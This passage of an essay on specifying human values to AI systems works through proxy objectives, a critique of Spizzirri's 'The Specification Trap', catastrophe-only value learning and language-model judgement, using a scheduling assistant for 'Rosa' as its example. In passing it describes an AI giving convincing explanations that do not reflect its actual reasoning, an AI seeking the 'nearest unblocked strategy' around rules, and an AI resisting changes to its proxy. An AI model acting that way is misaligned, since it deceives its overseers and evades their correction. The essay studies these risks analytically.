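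They show that the robot can improve matters if its proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities. If it makes only small changes, what it adds to those attributes is worth more than what it takes from the others. The person must update the proxy before the order of the sensitivities changes. The robot also must not waste anything. In the worst case, a robot that could waste time might cut Rosa's rest by an hour to add a second of exercise, and she would be better off switching it off immediately.

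The robot could instead leave every uncounted attribute as it is. This prevents the decline but may prevent most of the gains too. If Rosa has already used all four hours, and her time with friends and her rest must stay at 1.5 hours each, the assistant can only redivide the remaining hour between exercise and Spanish. It would also have to avoid affecting things nobody had told it about.

The two methods work better together. Suppose Rosa spends 0.5 hours on exercise, 0.8 on Spanish, 1.2 with friends and 1.5 resting, an evening worth −0.33. The assistant counts only the activities with the highest and lowest sensitivities, exercise and rest, and gives each an hour, which raises the value to −0.04. Rosa then tells it to count Spanish and friends instead, and it gives each of those an hour too. She now has her best possible evening, although the assistant never counted more than two activities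 at once.

In this model, the person knows everything they care about and can see every change, and is limited only in communicating with the robot. A real person may not notice a friendship weakening until it is too late to repair. The method also requires the robot to change things slowly enough for the person to respond, and not to prevent the person from changing its proxy.

### The case against updating

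In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that even a well-updated proxy for human values cannot keep an AI system aligned as it gains abilities, acts more independently and meets new situations. The argument covers any method that represents values as a formal object, such as a reward function or a set of written principles, and has the system optimise towards it. Such methods can still make AI systems safer and more useful.

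Part of the argument is that facts about what people do don't imply what anyone ought to do. This agrees with Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion that a learner needs normative assumptions as well as data. Spizzirri objects that such an assumption only moves the problem, because assuming that people have a utility function is itself a commitment about values. It is, but people can state and debate that commitment or choose a different one. The need for a normative assumption doesn't show that no reasonable one exists.

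Spizzirri also relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often can't be measured on a common scale. A set of utility functions can represent preferences that don't rank every option, but a system that acts still has to pick one. Spizzirri thinks it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking about every decision isn't practical. But an assistant can ask about only some decisions, such as which flat Rosa wants, and choose between two similar bus seats on its own.

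People also have to act when their values conflict. If having to do so shows that a machine isn't aligned, it seems to count equally against the systems that Spizzirri prefers, whose values would develop through interaction with people. Those systems would also have to choose between liberty and equality when they couldn't have both.

The case is strongest for changes that AI systems themselves cause. Suppose engineers train a system to be transparent, which they take to mean that it explains its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The engineers now need to distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones. More ratings won't teach the system the difference if the raters can't tell the two apart.

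However, once somebody has noticed the distinction, researchers can look for evidence other than ratings, for example inside the system. The update will be late, and how much this matters depends on how fast things change. Suppose the error in the assistant's picture of what Rosa wants grows by 1 unit each month, and a monthly update then halves the total error. The error left after each update levels off at 1 unit. But if the assistant's influence on her life made the amount added double every month, the remaining error would eventually double every month too. Spizzirri gives good examples of such changes but doesn't show that they must outpace the updates.

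Finally, Spizzirri argues that the three problems make each other worse. The system can learn values from behaviour only if people's values agree, and to weigh conflicting values it needs reasons that behaviour can't provide. Both solutions become outdated as the meanings of the values change. So designers can't finish solving one problem before they start on the others, but they can make partial progress on each in turn, just as the assistant could start with a rough guess about which errors matter most to Rosa and correct it later.

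Spizzirri accepts that designers who want values to develop through interaction must still specify the system's architecture, its training environment and what counts as success. They would also find it at least as hard to check whether the resulting values were genuine. Spizzirri still thinks partial specification, revised over time, may work in practice if it covers processes and constraints rather than a complete set of values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend something similar.

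### Asking less of the system

An AI system may need much less detail about people's values if it only has to avoid disasters. One reply to Christiano suggested learning only the values that are relevant to catastrophic actions, such as taking power away from people. A short description of some human limitations might then remove most of the risk, even if the system couldn't tell whether people wanted a new city to be more like New York or Jakarta.

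For Rosa's evenings, a narrow aim could be to give every activity at least half an hour. If the assistant uses all four hours, the worst evening it can then plan gives 2.5 hours to one activity and half an hour to each of the others, which is worth −1.16. The rule prevents anything worse without any information about how she weighs the activities, but it protects only the activities on its list. If she also phones her mother and nobody has listed the calls, the assistant may stop leaving time for them.

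Listing disasters is probably easier than listing everything people want, because people agree more about disasters. Most people would rather not die or lose control of their own lives, whatever their other preferences. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations need only lead it to behave safely on the inputs it actually receives that give it a chance to go rogue.

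According to the essay, this doesn't remove every concern. An AI that also has long-term goals may look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to the forbidden action that its other motivations still allow. If Rosa's assistant can't send her to work before six, it may send her at one minute past, or have her come home at midnight when the roads are empty again. Each new rule protects her from only one plan because the assistant still has no variable for sleep.

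Another proposal is to define the target as whatever people would conclude after deliberating. The system would use a model of how people behave to guide the deliberation, instead of looking for values behind their behaviour. Its designers wouldn't need to list the variables in advance, because people would raise them as they deliberated. For example, if Rosa considered starting work before dawn, she would soon mention sleep.

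But if the system only predicts what she would conclude, the model it uses can also leave out sleep, so it may wrongly predict that she would approve. Real deliberation avoids this mistake but takes her time, so she can use it only for important decisions. Her conclusion can also depend on how she deliberates.

### What language models already know

Language models learn from a huge amount of writing about what people enjoy, regret and fear, so designers may no longer need to list the variables themselves. *What's In My Human Feedback?* showed that a language model can name features that a program found in people's choices. An assistant built on a language model could probably predict that people dislike getting up at four in the morning, even without a variable for sleep.

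*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that value identification, the problem of specifying valuable outcomes to an advanced AI, becomes easier if a language model can judge outcomes about as well as people can. Engineers could then use the model's judgements in the AI's objective, though they would still have to make the AI pursue it. The essay's example is GPT-4, a language model from 2023. One objection is that GPT-4 may understand human values without caring about them, and that the hard part was always to make an AI care. The essay agrees that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never thought the problem was just getting an AI to understand human values, but notes that they also emphasised value identification.

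More recent evidence suggests that broad knowledge helps more with people in general than with particular individuals. In 2025, Centaur did well on a new kind of task, but the digital twins in the mega-study captured little of how one person differs from another. Rosa's assistant may have learned that people care about sleep and still have to ask how much she would mind losing an hour of it. Neither study tested whether a system can safely optimise what it has learned.

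A language model's judgement could take all of Rosa's activities into account, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem might no longer apply, because it requires the proxy to ignore something. But errors in that judgement could still do harm. If the model greatly overrated one rare option, as the assistant overrated the frozen canal, a machine that maximised the model's score would choose that option every day. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that companies now produce, including learned ones. Human writing contains many bits of information about what people want, but it may not contain enough for a very capable system to optimise safely.

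The assistant could instead use a language model to identify what its own variables leave out. Before changing Rosa's working hours, it could prompt the model to list what the new schedule might damage, then ask her about the most serious possibilities. The list would have to include sleep, but not how much she values it.
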